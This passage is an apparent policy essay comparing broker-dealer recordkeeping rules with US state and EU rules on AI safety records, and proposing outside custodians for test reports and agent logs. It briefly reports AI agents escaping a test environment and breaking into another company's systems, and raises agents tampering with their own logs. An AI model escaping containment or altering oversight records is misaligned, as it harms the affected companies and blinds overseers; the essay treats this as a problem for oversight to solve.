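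The rule may change. Cleary Gottlieb (2026) connects the SEC's planned clarification of "business as such" to the off-channel cases. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reports that the SEC might remove the phrase altogether. This proposal and a similar one for investment advisers were due in October 2026.

On 30 November, Corso (2026) reported in *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* that the SEC had told the White House it could soon propose the changes for advisers. It is unclear whether the broker-dealer proposal has got that far. The judge in the Arete case applied the existing phrase and decided that texts about soliciting customers and raising funds were plainly broker-dealer business. The phrase may be harder to apply to a message between colleagues that mentions a client in passing.

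SIFMA also wants the SEC to abolish third-party undertakings, which it says discourage firms from using modern cloud storage. If the SEC did so, Rule 17a-4 would involve outsiders even less, making it a still weaker precedent for third-party custody.

### The SEC loses its own chairman's texts

While the SEC was fining firms for failing to keep messages, it lost nearly a year of text messages from its own chair, Gary Gensler. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Avoidable Errors Led to the Loss of Former SEC Chair Gary Gensler's Text Messages* (2025) explains how this happened. On 6 July 2023, his government phone stopped communicating with the system that managed the agency's phones, although it otherwise worked normally. In August, the SEC's IT office set the system to wipe any phone that had been out of contact for 45 days, because it assumed that nobody was using those phones.

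On 6 September Gensler arrived at work and noticed that the SEC's apps had disappeared from his phone. The wipe that removed them deletes only content the SEC controls, so his texts were still there. But the IT staff, hurrying to help him, reset the phone to its factory state, which deleted everything. They had last backed it up on 18 October 2022, three weeks after the SEC announced its September 2022 penalties.

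The office had several chances to prevent the loss. Four reports listed the phone as inactive, and the system emailed an alert to contractors, who overlooked it among many others. The reset also destroyed the phone's logs, and the office did not consistently save the management system's logs until 18 July. As a result, nobody could work out why the phone had lost contact.

The SEC then looked for the other people's copies, much as the CFTC had done at Morgan Stanley. Gensler's staff listed 34 employees he probably texted most, and the IT office searched their phones. The Inspector General reviewed about 1,500 messages the SEC had recovered this way and from other sources. Gensler and his staff had said he usually texted about things like scheduling and transport. That was true of 56% of the recovered conversations, but 38% concerned the agency's work, including when it would sue certain crypto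 trading platforms. People can evidently misjudge what they text about, which is another reason not to rely on the annual declarations banks collected from their staff.

The Inspector General called the loss inadvertent. The SEC took four months to report the loss to the Inspector General, who found no evidence that the delay was meant to hide it. The SEC didn't tell the National Archives, which oversees federal records, until June 2025.

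This doesn't excuse the bankers, who chose to use their own phones against their firms' policies, while Gensler was using an agency-issued phone. But a broker-dealer that lost required records through the same mistakes would still have broken Rule 17a-4. A fine might make the firm more careful with its backups, but copying each message to an archive as it is sent is more reliable, because wiping the phone then destroys nothing important. The same approach would protect an AI developer's test logs, which an automatic clean-up could otherwise delete before anyone backs them up.

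In March 2024 the SEC removed the texting app from most of its phones and encouraged staff to use a messaging app that works only between SEC devices. The Inspector General warned that this might lead staff to do business through unauthorized channels.

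## What safety records must AI developers keep today, and who holds them?

The three US state laws on frontier AI, in California, New York and Illinois, require large developers to publish documents about catastrophic risk, but they require very little about the tests and discussions behind those documents. A developer that deleted its only copy of a test log would probably not break any of these laws unless its own published safety policy had promised to keep the log, whereas a broker-dealer that deleted its only copy of a customer's order would break Rule 17a-4. The European Union expects more of AI developers, through a voluntary code that supplements its AI Act.

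Suppose that in March 2028 a developer tests whether a new model will help someone make a biological weapon. In the first round, the model gives useful help in 40 of 200 attempts. Staff add a filter and test again, and the number falls to 2 in 200. One researcher writes a memo arguing that the filter is easy to get around, but managers meet and approve the model for release in June 2028. The developer now has transcripts of 400 attempts, two test reports, the memo and the minutes of the meeting. If someone later used the model in an attack, an investigator would want all of these records.

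### California's rule for redacted documents

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. A large developer must produce:

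- A frontier AI framework, which it publishes on its website, describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The developer must follow the framework and review it at least once a year.
- A transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. The developer must publish it by the time of release and include summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
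- A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own internal use of its models. This goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.
- A report to the same office on any critical safety incident, within 15 days of discovering it.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

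Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This is the only retention period in SB 53, and the Act doesn't specify when it starts. If the developer in the example redacts the name of a pathogen from its June 2028 transparency report, it must presumably keep the name until June 2033. The developer may then delete the name, even if people are still using the model.

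The transcripts, test reports, memo and minutes get no such protection. The transparency report needs only summaries, which can leave out a great deal without any redaction. The developer might write that it had found a risk, added a filter and judged the remaining risk acceptable. That sentence contains no redactions, so on a literal reading the developer has no unredacted version to keep.

Under SB 53, the developer holds the unredacted information but doesn't have to store it in any particular form or protect it from changes. The law doesn't expressly give any official the right to see it. California's attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

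The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or file a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks, or doesn't follow its own framework. Failing to keep unredacted information is not among these violations. A developer that promised in its framework to keep its test records would risk a penalty for deleting them, but each developer writes its own framework and can leave that promise out.

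### New York removed its duty to keep testing records

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version requires much the same documents as SB 53 and has the same five-year rule for redactions.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act required much more of developers. They had to keep their unredacted safety protocol and testing records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years, according to the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The *Guide to the RAISE Act* adds that the state's attorney general could see the unredacted protocol on request. The governor signed that version in December 2025 but had negotiated an amendment with legislators, which she signed on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives both dates). The amendment replaced the earlier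 text with one close to California's. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

A similar California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to keep an unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was available, plus five years, and to give the attorney general access. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Legislators in both states therefore considered longer retention periods and a right of access, so the gap in the present laws is unlikely to be an oversight.

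In the example, New York's first version would have required the developer to keep the two test reports and probably the transcripts. Under the final version, the developer can delete them on the day it releases the model, unless its framework promises to keep them.

New York's regulator has more room to add requirements than California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers, will administer the Act. The office may consider requiring developers to report or publish more information, including what happened after a critical incident. It could probably use this power to obtain some of the underlying records, though the Act doesn't mention inspections. It will also learn of incidents sooner than its Californian counterpart, because developers must report them within 72 hours. As in California, failing to keep unredacted information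 is not on the list of violations that carry a penalty.

### An Illinois auditor may have to leave without copies

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's main section, which covers the framework, the transparency reports and the rule on redactions. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

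The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. In the example, an auditor checking whether the developer had followed its framework could probably ask for both test reports, the memo and the minutes. However, to protect trade secrets or public safety, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, and may restrict taking notes and copying, keeping or removing materials. The auditor might therefore read the researcher's memo without keeping a copy, and if someone at the developer rewrote it a month later, no outsider could compare the two versions.

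These restrictions conflict somewhat with the Act's requirement that the audit be consistent with generally accepted auditing standards. Auditors normally document the evidence for their conclusions so that others can check their work. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring the auditor's report to describe the nature of the information the auditor used. If the report mentioned a memo about the filter, for example, there would at least be a record that the memo had existed.

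The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". If "a frontier model" means any frontier model, a developer that always has one deployed must keep its audit reports indefinitely, far longer than it must keep anything the auditor examined.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with redactions and send the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact what they see. The Act also exempts from public disclosure any unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers that officials hold. Legislators evidently thought officials might obtain some of these, perhaps through an investigation.

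The maximum penalties are the same as New York's. A developer can be penalized for failing to have an audit but not for failing to keep a record. The auditor can still report that the developer lost something it had to keep under the five-year rule on redactions. The other two states have no such check on that rule.

### The EU code requires descriptions of the tests

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document them, and it places extra duties on developers of models that pose systemic (large-scale) risk. Developers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply, but under its Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

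A developer that signs must keep detailed descriptions of four things:

1. The model's architecture.
2. How the model fits into AI systems, as far as the developer knows.
3. The evaluations it carried out under the chapter, including their results.
4. The safety mitigations it put in place.

The developer must keep this documentation for at least ten years after putting the model on the market and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. In the example, a detailed description of the evaluations should include both the 40 successes and the 2, and the developer would have to keep it until at least June 2038. It is unclear whether the developer would also have to keep the transcripts, so an investigator might have to rely on the developer's account of them.

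Developers must also track the "key decisions" in their risk assessment, which should include the decision to release the model despite the researcher's memo. But they needn't keep this information in one place, and may wait to compile it until the AI Office asks. The ten-year period appears before this duty in the text and doesn't seem to apply to it. A developer that compiles its reasons two years later will rely on memory and surviving messages. It will also know how the release turned out, and may be tempted to make its managers' reasons look better than they were.

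The code is stricter about incidents. It warns that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a developer learns of a serious incident, so it calls for developers to track that information in advance. The documentation must include an analysis of the incident's causes, with the model's relevant inputs and outputs. Developers must keep it for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

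The code's separate Transparency chapter also offers limited protection against alteration. According to the law firm Freshfields, developers must protect documented information from "unintended alterations". That should cover a corrupted file or a careless overwrite, but apparently not a manager who deliberately changes 40 successes to 4. Developers must keep the chapter's documentation for at least ten years. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes this documentation as covering matters such as technical specifications, datasets and energy use.

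The AI Office receives some material without having to ask. Developers must give it access to their unredacted safety framework within five business days of approving the framework, and must send it reports on serious incidents. If a developer later edits its own copy of an incident report, the AI Office's copy doesn't change. The same is true of reports to the three US states. For these few documents, the AI rules put a copy outside the firm, which Rule 17a-4 doesn't do for a broker-dealer's records.

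The code sets no fines, but under the AI Act developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

### How the AI rules compare with Rule 17a-4

| | Rule 17a-4 | California and New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined list of records | Yes, together with Rule 17a-3 | Only documents to publish or file | The same, plus an annual audit report | Four detailed descriptions, key decisions and incident records |
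| Retention period | Mostly three or six years | Five years, for redacted information only | Five years for redacted information; deployment plus five years for audit reports | Ten years from release for the descriptions; five years for incident records |
| Protection against alteration | Write-once storage or an audit trail | None | None | Against unintended changes, under the Transparency chapter |
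| Outside holder | Not required | Not required, though state offices receive filings | Not required, and the developer may stop the auditor keeping copies | Not required, though the AI Office receives some reports |
| Outside access guarantee | An undertaking from a third party or one of the firm's executives | None | The auditor's right to necessary materials | The developer's commitment to answer the AI Office's requests |
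| Routine inspection | Yes, by the SEC and examining authorities | None | Annual audit from 2028, by an auditor the developer hires | None in the documentation measures |

Neither the AI rules nor Rule 17a-4 requires an outsider to hold the underlying records. They differ most in the first row. A broker-dealer must make and keep an order ticket for each order, so an examiner knows that a ticket should exist and can ask where it is. If no law required a developer to record its first round of tests, nobody can know that a record should exist and ask where it is, and better storage or an outside custodian wouldn't change that.

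This weakness is plainest in the California and New York laws. A developer must have a framework and summarize the risk assessments it carries out under that framework, but it decides how much of the work to write down. It could run both rounds of tests, publish an accurate paragraph about them and delete everything else.

Illinois's law has the same weakness but partly offsets it. An auditor who finds no test records can report that there's little evidence the developer followed its framework, which gives the developer a reason to keep them at least until the next audit. The strength of this incentive will depend on the auditors. Under the Act, they need to determine only whether the developer has "substantially complied", and an auditor who hopes to be hired again may accept a short written summary as proof.

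The EU code is much better in this respect, because a developer can't describe its evaluations and their results in detail without recording something. It is unclear how much detail is enough, and whether the developer must keep earlier versions when it updates a description. Developers that haven't signed the code must find another way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

The missing list may matter less for test results, which developers have their own reasons to keep. They need old results to compare one model with the next. The state laws also excuse a false statement about risk if it was reasonable and made in good faith, which is easier to prove with records. But developers have the least reason to keep the records an investigator would most want. The second test report would help the developer defend its decision to release the model, while the researcher's memo would mostly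 help someone suing the developer.

A detailed list of records would soon go out of date, but the EU code avoids this by naming broad categories, such as evaluations, results and mitigations. A state could use the same categories and add the original test outputs and each report as first written. These categories and additions would cover everything in the example except the memo and the minutes, which would need a category for internal advice and decisions about release.

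A list would also need a penalty to enforce it. JPMorgan's broker-dealer paid the SEC $125 million for failing to keep messages. New York and Illinois can each seek at most $3 million for each repeat violation, which is 0.6% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Neither state lists a failure to keep records among the violations it penalizes.

Without routine inspections, even a developer that broke a promise to keep its test records might never face a penalty. A FINRA examiner can ask for a month of a broker's messages without suspecting wrongdoing, but the state offices mostly wait for developers to send them documents. If the developer in the example deleted its first test report, officials might learn of it only from an employee. California and Illinois protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation if they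 report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Deleting the report might not count as either, so an employee who reported the deletion might not be protected.

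## How could an outside custodian hold AI safety records?

The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 for checking on AI developers would let outsiders inspect safety records but leave the records with the developer. A custodian is an outside body that holds records, whether or not it can read them. If a manager rewrote a test report after an inspection, the custodian would still have the earlier version. No one seems to have published a detailed plan for such a custodian, though several proposals contain parts of one.

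### Inspectors who leave the records behind

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent auditors to have secure access to developers' non-public information, including incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs. They describe four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks, costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. Only the highest level, which aims to catch deliberate deception, includes tamper-evident logging (logging that reveals any change) across the developer's infrastructure, and they consider that level infeasible today. However, a developer could already give an outsider a copy of a test report to keep, since the report is a single file.

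*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators much the same access as a developer's own risk staff, usually in the developer's offices. METR, an organization that tests frontier models, tried this at Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators couldn't directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

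Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer and its evaluators could restrict offsite copies and agree on rules for escrowing the evaluators' notes and other sensitive material. These measures are meant to prevent leaks, not to preserve evidence, and the escrow might not include the developer's original documents. If it held only an evaluator's notes recording "40 of 200", and the developer later reported 4, a court would have to decide which figure to believe.

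*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) also proposes giving an outside party access to a developer's records without custody of them. A reviewer would read internal documents and interview staff to check whether the developer follows its own safety framework.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a plan that is closer to outside custody. Developers would have to share their safety test results, and regulators could eventually decide whether to allow a release. A regulator that received the results would have its own copy, though the plan is meant more to control releases than to preserve evidence.

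Some of this work borrows from securities regulation, but none of it seems to use Rule 17a-4 as a model for safety records. Brundage and colleagues look to FINRA and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed US companies. Charnock and colleagues cite the SEC's rules on auditors' independence. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) applies an SEC rule on risk controls to AI agents that trade securities. Business Law Today's *AI Prompts and Responses* discusses Rule 17a-4, but its subject is whether brokers must keep their exchanges with chatbots as records.

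### Software that reveals changes

Engineers have built several systems that record what AI agents do and make the records hard to change secretly. One common method is to include a digital fingerprint of each entry in the next, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. But someone who controls the storage could change an entry and then recalculate the whole chain, a weakness *AuditWeave* (2026) acknowledges in its own system. Regularly sending the latest fingerprint to an independent service would fix this, but *AuditWeave* leaves that for future work. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite, for the same purpose.

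*NovaFabric* (2026) can keep agents' records in write-once storage, including the compliance mode of Amazon's S3 Object Lock. A company can also place a legal hold, which blocks deletion during a lawsuit or investigation. But someone with administrator rights can release the hold, so the hold alone doesn't protect the records from the people in charge.

These fingerprints cannot restore a lost record. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking how a company trained a model, posts such fingerprints to a blockchain and relies on the company to keep the underlying evidence available. If a developer deleted its test report, only a copy held outside the company could replace it.

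### Three ways to lodge a test report

Suppose the developer whose model gave useful help with a biological weapon in 40 of 200 attempts in March 2028 must, by law or contract, file its report of that test with an outside custodian before releasing the model in June. If the model came out and the custodian had no report, anyone who knew of the rule could ask where the report was.

Under a *guaranteed access* arrangement, the developer keeps the report on its own servers and tells the outsider that it exists. The outsider has a working login and promises to download the report for a regulator if the developer won't provide it. A broker-dealer's designated third party makes a similar promise.

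With a *sealed copy*, the developer encrypts the report, sends it to a custodian and keeps the only key. Some broker-dealers already store their archives with cloud companies this way.

The developer should deposit a cryptographic commitment along with the sealed file. The commitment is a code that fixes a document's content without revealing it, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that nobody can later open it to a different value. Encryption alone doesn't always guarantee this. With some common methods, a dishonest developer could build a file that decrypts to two different texts under two different keys, then choose which key to hand over.

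Other people can read an *openable copy* of the report without the developer's consent under conditions set in the deposit agreement. These might include a court order, a serious incident involving the model, a request that the developer has ignored for ten days, and insolvency.

The custodian could hold the key alone, but splitting it would be safer. A regulator, the custodian and an independent evaluator could each hold a part, and any two parts would open the file. A thief or rogue official with only one part couldn't read it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a related scheme, in which several parties must approve a training run before it can start, and lists unsolved problems, including how to manage the keys, what to do when a party doesn't respond, and who chooses the parties. Requiring only two of the three parts means the file can still be opened if one key-holder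 doesn't respond, but the choice of key-holders would probably be as contentious for safety records as for training runs.

| Event | Guaranteed access | Sealed copy | Openable copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer changes 40 to 4 in its own copy | The outsider downloads the false version | The custodian's copy still says 40, but only the developer can open it | Two key-holders can open the copy and find 40, once a condition is met |
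| Developer refuses a request | The outsider downloads the report, unless the developer has cancelled its login | The custodian can show that it holds a file but can't read it | The key-holders can open the copy after ten days |
| Developer goes bankrupt | Access lasts only while someone keeps the servers running | The file survives, but the key may not | The key-holders can open the copy |
| Developer stops paying the outsider | The outsider may end its service, though the developer still has the report | The custodian may delete the file | The custodian may delete the file |

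A commitment lodged in March would improve guaranteed access too, because it would expose the altered report, though not the original number.

A developer with something to hide has a good reason to lose the key to a sealed copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, meaning they assume the missing evidence would have counted against the company. A regulator could treat a lost key the same way. That might deter a solvent company, but it would matter much less to a bankrupt one.

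Bankruptcy might also complicate custody of an openable copy, because a trustee or creditors could argue that the report is company property and therefore theirs to control. The law or contract behind the deposit would need to settle this in advance.

Unpaid bills are easier to deal with, at least for test reports. If the developer's 400 transcripts from its two rounds of testing were each 5,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and each token took up 4 bytes, together they would take up 8 megabytes. The developer could pay for ten years of storage when it deposited them. A rule could also forbid custodians to delete records over unpaid fees, as the SEC does for broker-dealers' cloud contracts.

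An outside copy doesn't help if the developer wrote 4 instead of 40 in its original report. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit that relies on a company's own logs "a narrative, not evidence". An auditor could check the number by repeating the test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to repeat a sample of a company's evaluations from their second level of assurance upwards. If the auditor got 38 successes in 200 attempts and the lodged report listed 4, the developer would have to explain the difference and couldn't claim that it had reported 40 all along. To make the repeat test possible, the developer would also have to keep the version of the model that it tested, without the filter it added later.

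Only the openable copy still works when the developer is determined to hide the report, so it is probably the best arrangement for short documents such as test reports and release decisions. Transcripts are harder because they may contain instructions for making a weapon. A sealed copy might be a sensible compromise for them, since investigators could use the openable report to learn what the sealed transcripts should contain.

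### How much storage would agent logs need?

Test reports are small, but an investigator might also want the logs of the AI agents that increasingly do a developer's own work. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that these logs include the agent's prompts, its reasoning, its final actions, and the web pages and other outside information it received.

Anthropic's figure for September 2026 was 30,000 agents running at once. Assume that each agent writes 50 tokens a second, day and night, and that a token takes up 4 bytes. The agents then produce:

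30,000 × 50 × 4 = 6 million bytes a second

Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, this comes to about 0.52 terabytes, or about 190 terabytes a year. An ordinary office internet connection could carry this data, and one large storage cabinet could hold a year's worth.

Starting in December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require providers of certain high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, according to *Agentic process evidence* (2026). That duty doesn't cover a developer's internal agents as such, but a custodian would need about 95 terabytes to keep those agents' logs for six months and nearly 950 to keep them for five years. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing the five-year archive would cost about $230,000 a year, a small sum for a frontier developer.

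The 0.5 terabytes covers only the text that agents write. It leaves out what they read, such as code, documents and web pages, which may be far more. If agents read ten tokens for each one they write, the total rises to nearly 6 terabytes a day. It would rise much further if the system saved the whole conversation again at each step. The 0.5 terabytes also omits images, backup copies, indexes and customers' conversations with the models. Text compresses well and many agents probably spend part of the day waiting, which would lower the total. The true figure could still easily be ten times higher, and it will grow as developers run more agents.

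Storage is still unlikely to be the main obstacle, because reading the logs costs more than keeping them. METR and Redwood reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries for the investigation at OpenAI. They had to delegate much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues estimate that the analysis cost roughly $400,000. A custodian could keep every log for five years without anyone being able to afford to read more than a small fraction of them. It would therefore make sense to keep the logs in bulk and open them only for particular incidents or random checks.

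### Theft of dangerous or secret material

A developer's records can contain trade secrets, security details and, in this example, information that could help someone make a biological weapon. Each extra copy creates another opportunity for theft. Homewood and colleagues warn that a reviewer who stored such information badly would give attackers a way to get it. They cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon's cloud business noticed a faulty setting during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data.

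The figure of about twelve incidents a year across all public companies probably understates the risk to a custodian. The study presumably counted only incidents that came to light, and a custodian serving several frontier developers would be a far more attractive target than most of those companies.

Officials with access to the records could also misuse them. In the debate over the Consolidated Audit Trail, the central database of US trading, SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce warned that an ill-intentioned regulator might use personal data to "stalk personal or political enemies", according to the trade publication PLANADVISER.

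Encryption addresses much of this objection. A thief could not read a sealed copy and would need two parts of the key to read an openable one. A file becomes vulnerable again when investigators open it, but they could read it on a monitored computer at the custodian's premises.

Investigators could sometimes get answers without reading the material. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic supplied a model and the UK's AI Safety Institute supplied biology questions. Both went into a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that ran only code both sides had approved. The evaluation took less than two hours. A custodian could use an enclave to count the successes in the 400 transcripts without showing anyone the instructions. Brundage and colleagues caution that such trials have so far covered only small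 systems that were not in commercial use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what is in place.

Keeping the only copy at the developer isn't safe either. If a developer's agents can escape from a test environment, they might reach the servers that hold their logs. A copy stored elsewhere would be harder for them to change.

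### Legal privilege and lawsuits

Legal privilege lets a company keep its lawyers' confidential advice out of court, but the company can lose that protection by showing the advice to outsiders. Sharing can also make unprivileged documents easier for opponents to obtain. Charnock and colleagues note that board minutes and incident reports may become subject to compelled disclosure once a developer shares them, which may make developers reluctant to hand them over.

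This is a good reason to leave legal advice out of the deposit, but not test results. A report that a model helped in 40 of 200 attempts is a technical finding, and a court could probably order the developer to produce it whether or not a custodian had a copy. The status of the researcher's memo about the filter is less clear. If she wrote it for her managers, it is probably an ordinary business document, but if the company's lawyers asked for it, they might claim privilege. A developer could exploit this by having its lawyers request any report likely to contain bad news. A deposit rule would need to specify who decides privilege claims, and preferably that depositing a document doesn't waive any privilege.

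The custodian might also receive subpoenas from people suing the developer. It could hand over only an encrypted file if it held a sealed copy, but a court could force a custodian with an openable copy to help open the report for reasons unrelated to safety. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators agree in advance to notify the developer of any legal demand, where the law allows, and to seek confidential treatment for sensitive material. A custodian could make the same promise.

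### What users typed

A copyright case against OpenAI shows how requiring a company to keep its logs can affect users' privacy. The New York Times and other publishers alleged that OpenAI's models could reproduce their articles word for word, and wanted the company to preserve ChatGPT's output as evidence. According to Law360's *OpenAI*, the court refused in January 2025 to order OpenAI to preserve all of the output, and asked whether the company could separate or anonymize the chats of users who wanted them deleted.

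Magistrate judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI on 13 May, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI (2025) protested the next day that this forced it to disregard its commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses and governments. Within days, the court denied its request to reconsider, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025). A district judge then rejected OpenAI's objections, citing a user agreement that let the company keep data for legal purposes, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

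An order of 9 October 2025 ended OpenAI's duty to keep new logs, but the logs it had already saved stayed accessible, according to *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025). For nearly five months, the company had been saving even temporary chats and the output it sold through its API. Willison notes that it had previously kept that material for 30 days.

OpenAI held the logs itself throughout, so the duty to keep them caused the loss of privacy, not outside custody. A custodian would have made the loss worse by adding a second place from which the chats could leak. The case is a strong argument against giving a custodian customers' conversations in bulk. It is a weak argument against handing over safety tests, because the developer's staff wrote the prompts in the 400 test transcripts and they contain no customer's secrets. Internal agent logs fall in between,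 because an agent may come across personal data while fixing a customer's problem.

A custodian could store personal data in encrypted form in a locked archive, then destroy the key if a user asked for the data to be deleted. NovaFabric's legal holds prevent this kind of deletion by keeping the key. But a developer that held the only key to a sealed copy could destroy the key to get rid of evidence and claim that it was protecting someone's privacy, so an outsider would need to approve such deletions.

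### Who pays the custodian

A custodian that depends on developers for its income may not want to upset them. Brundage and colleagues point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. They add that making the fee independent of the result isn't enough, because the auditor may still hope for more work.

This matters less for a custodian than for an auditor, as long as the custodian only accepts files and issues receipts, because those tasks give it no chance to favour the developer. If it holds a copy that can be opened under set conditions, however, someone has to decide whether those conditions are met. A custodian worried about losing a client might decide that a request was too vague or that an incident wasn't serious enough, which is another reason to give parts of the key to other bodies and leave the decision to them.

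Auditing rules elsewhere often treat a firm's independence as threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. A specialist custodian would struggle to stay below that threshold because there are so few frontier developers. If five of them shared one custodian and paid equally, each would provide 20% of its income. A large cloud company would stay below the threshold, but some have invested in the developers whose records they would hold. Cloud companies may also be unwilling to take the role. Even under Rule 17a-4, SIFMA (2025) reports, some refuse to sign the undertakings that broker-dealers need from them. A levy on all frontier developers, collected by a public body that also appointed the custodian, would avoid most of these conflicts but would require legislation.

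### Who could ask for the records

The SEC can demand broker-dealers' records without suspecting wrongdoing, but no US agency seems to have the same power over AI safety records. So even if a custodian kept a perfect archive, there might be nobody entitled to open it.

The federal government does have influence over releases. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted one group of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back a model. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme and notes that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. Officials who can delay a release could presumably insist on seeing a test report first. Without a statute, though, their demands could change from one model to the next, and the developer would have little assurance about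 who else might see the report.

A contract could fill part of the gap. The developer, a custodian and an evaluator such as METR could agree on what the developer must deposit and when the other two may open it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has already committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with ongoing access, and a deposit agreement would be a fairly small addition. The developer could later refuse to renew the agreement, but its original terms could remain in force for reports already deposited. If Congress created an inspecting authority in 2030, that authority could still request the report from March 2028.

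The auditors that Illinois requires from 2028 may use such an archive sooner, since they may have to leave without copies of the records they review. If a developer had deposited its test report with a custodian and let its auditors open that copy, an auditor in 2029 could compare it with the report on the developer's servers to check whether that report had changed since the previous auditor read it.

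## What would off-channel activity look like at an AI developer?

A custodian can only hold records that someone has made and sent to it. In the biological-weapon example, the researcher wrote a memo arguing that the filter was easy to get around. If she had typed the same warning into a chat that was automatically deleted overnight, and her managers had approved the release in a meeting without minutes, the developer would have had nothing to deposit. No court or regulator seems to have found that an AI developer made a safety decision this way. The documented cases concern other business matters, but show how easily a technology company can lose its staff's messages.

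### Google's deleted chats

The firmest findings concern Google, which trains the Gemini models, although the messages were about other parts of its business. In a lawsuit by the games company Epic over Google's app store, the judge heard testimony about why employees' chats were missing. In a later order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) restated its conclusion that Google had "willfully failed to preserve relevant, substantive business communications" on Google Chat.

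The Justice Department described how the deletion worked in a brief for its own case against Google. Employees could switch a chat's history on or off. Google generally kept chats with history on for 30 days to 18 months, but deleted the others after 24 hours. According to the brief, the deletions continued until 8 February 2023, well after Google had become a defendant. The brief also quotes an internal document, according to which people often went off the record "to discuss sensitive topics". If so, the deleted chats were more likely to matter than the rest.

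Google's employees could avoid the archive by changing a setting in an approved system, whereas bankers had to leave their firm's systems to do so. A regulator who collected the Google employees' personal phones would not have learned about this.

### A duty that starts with an investigation

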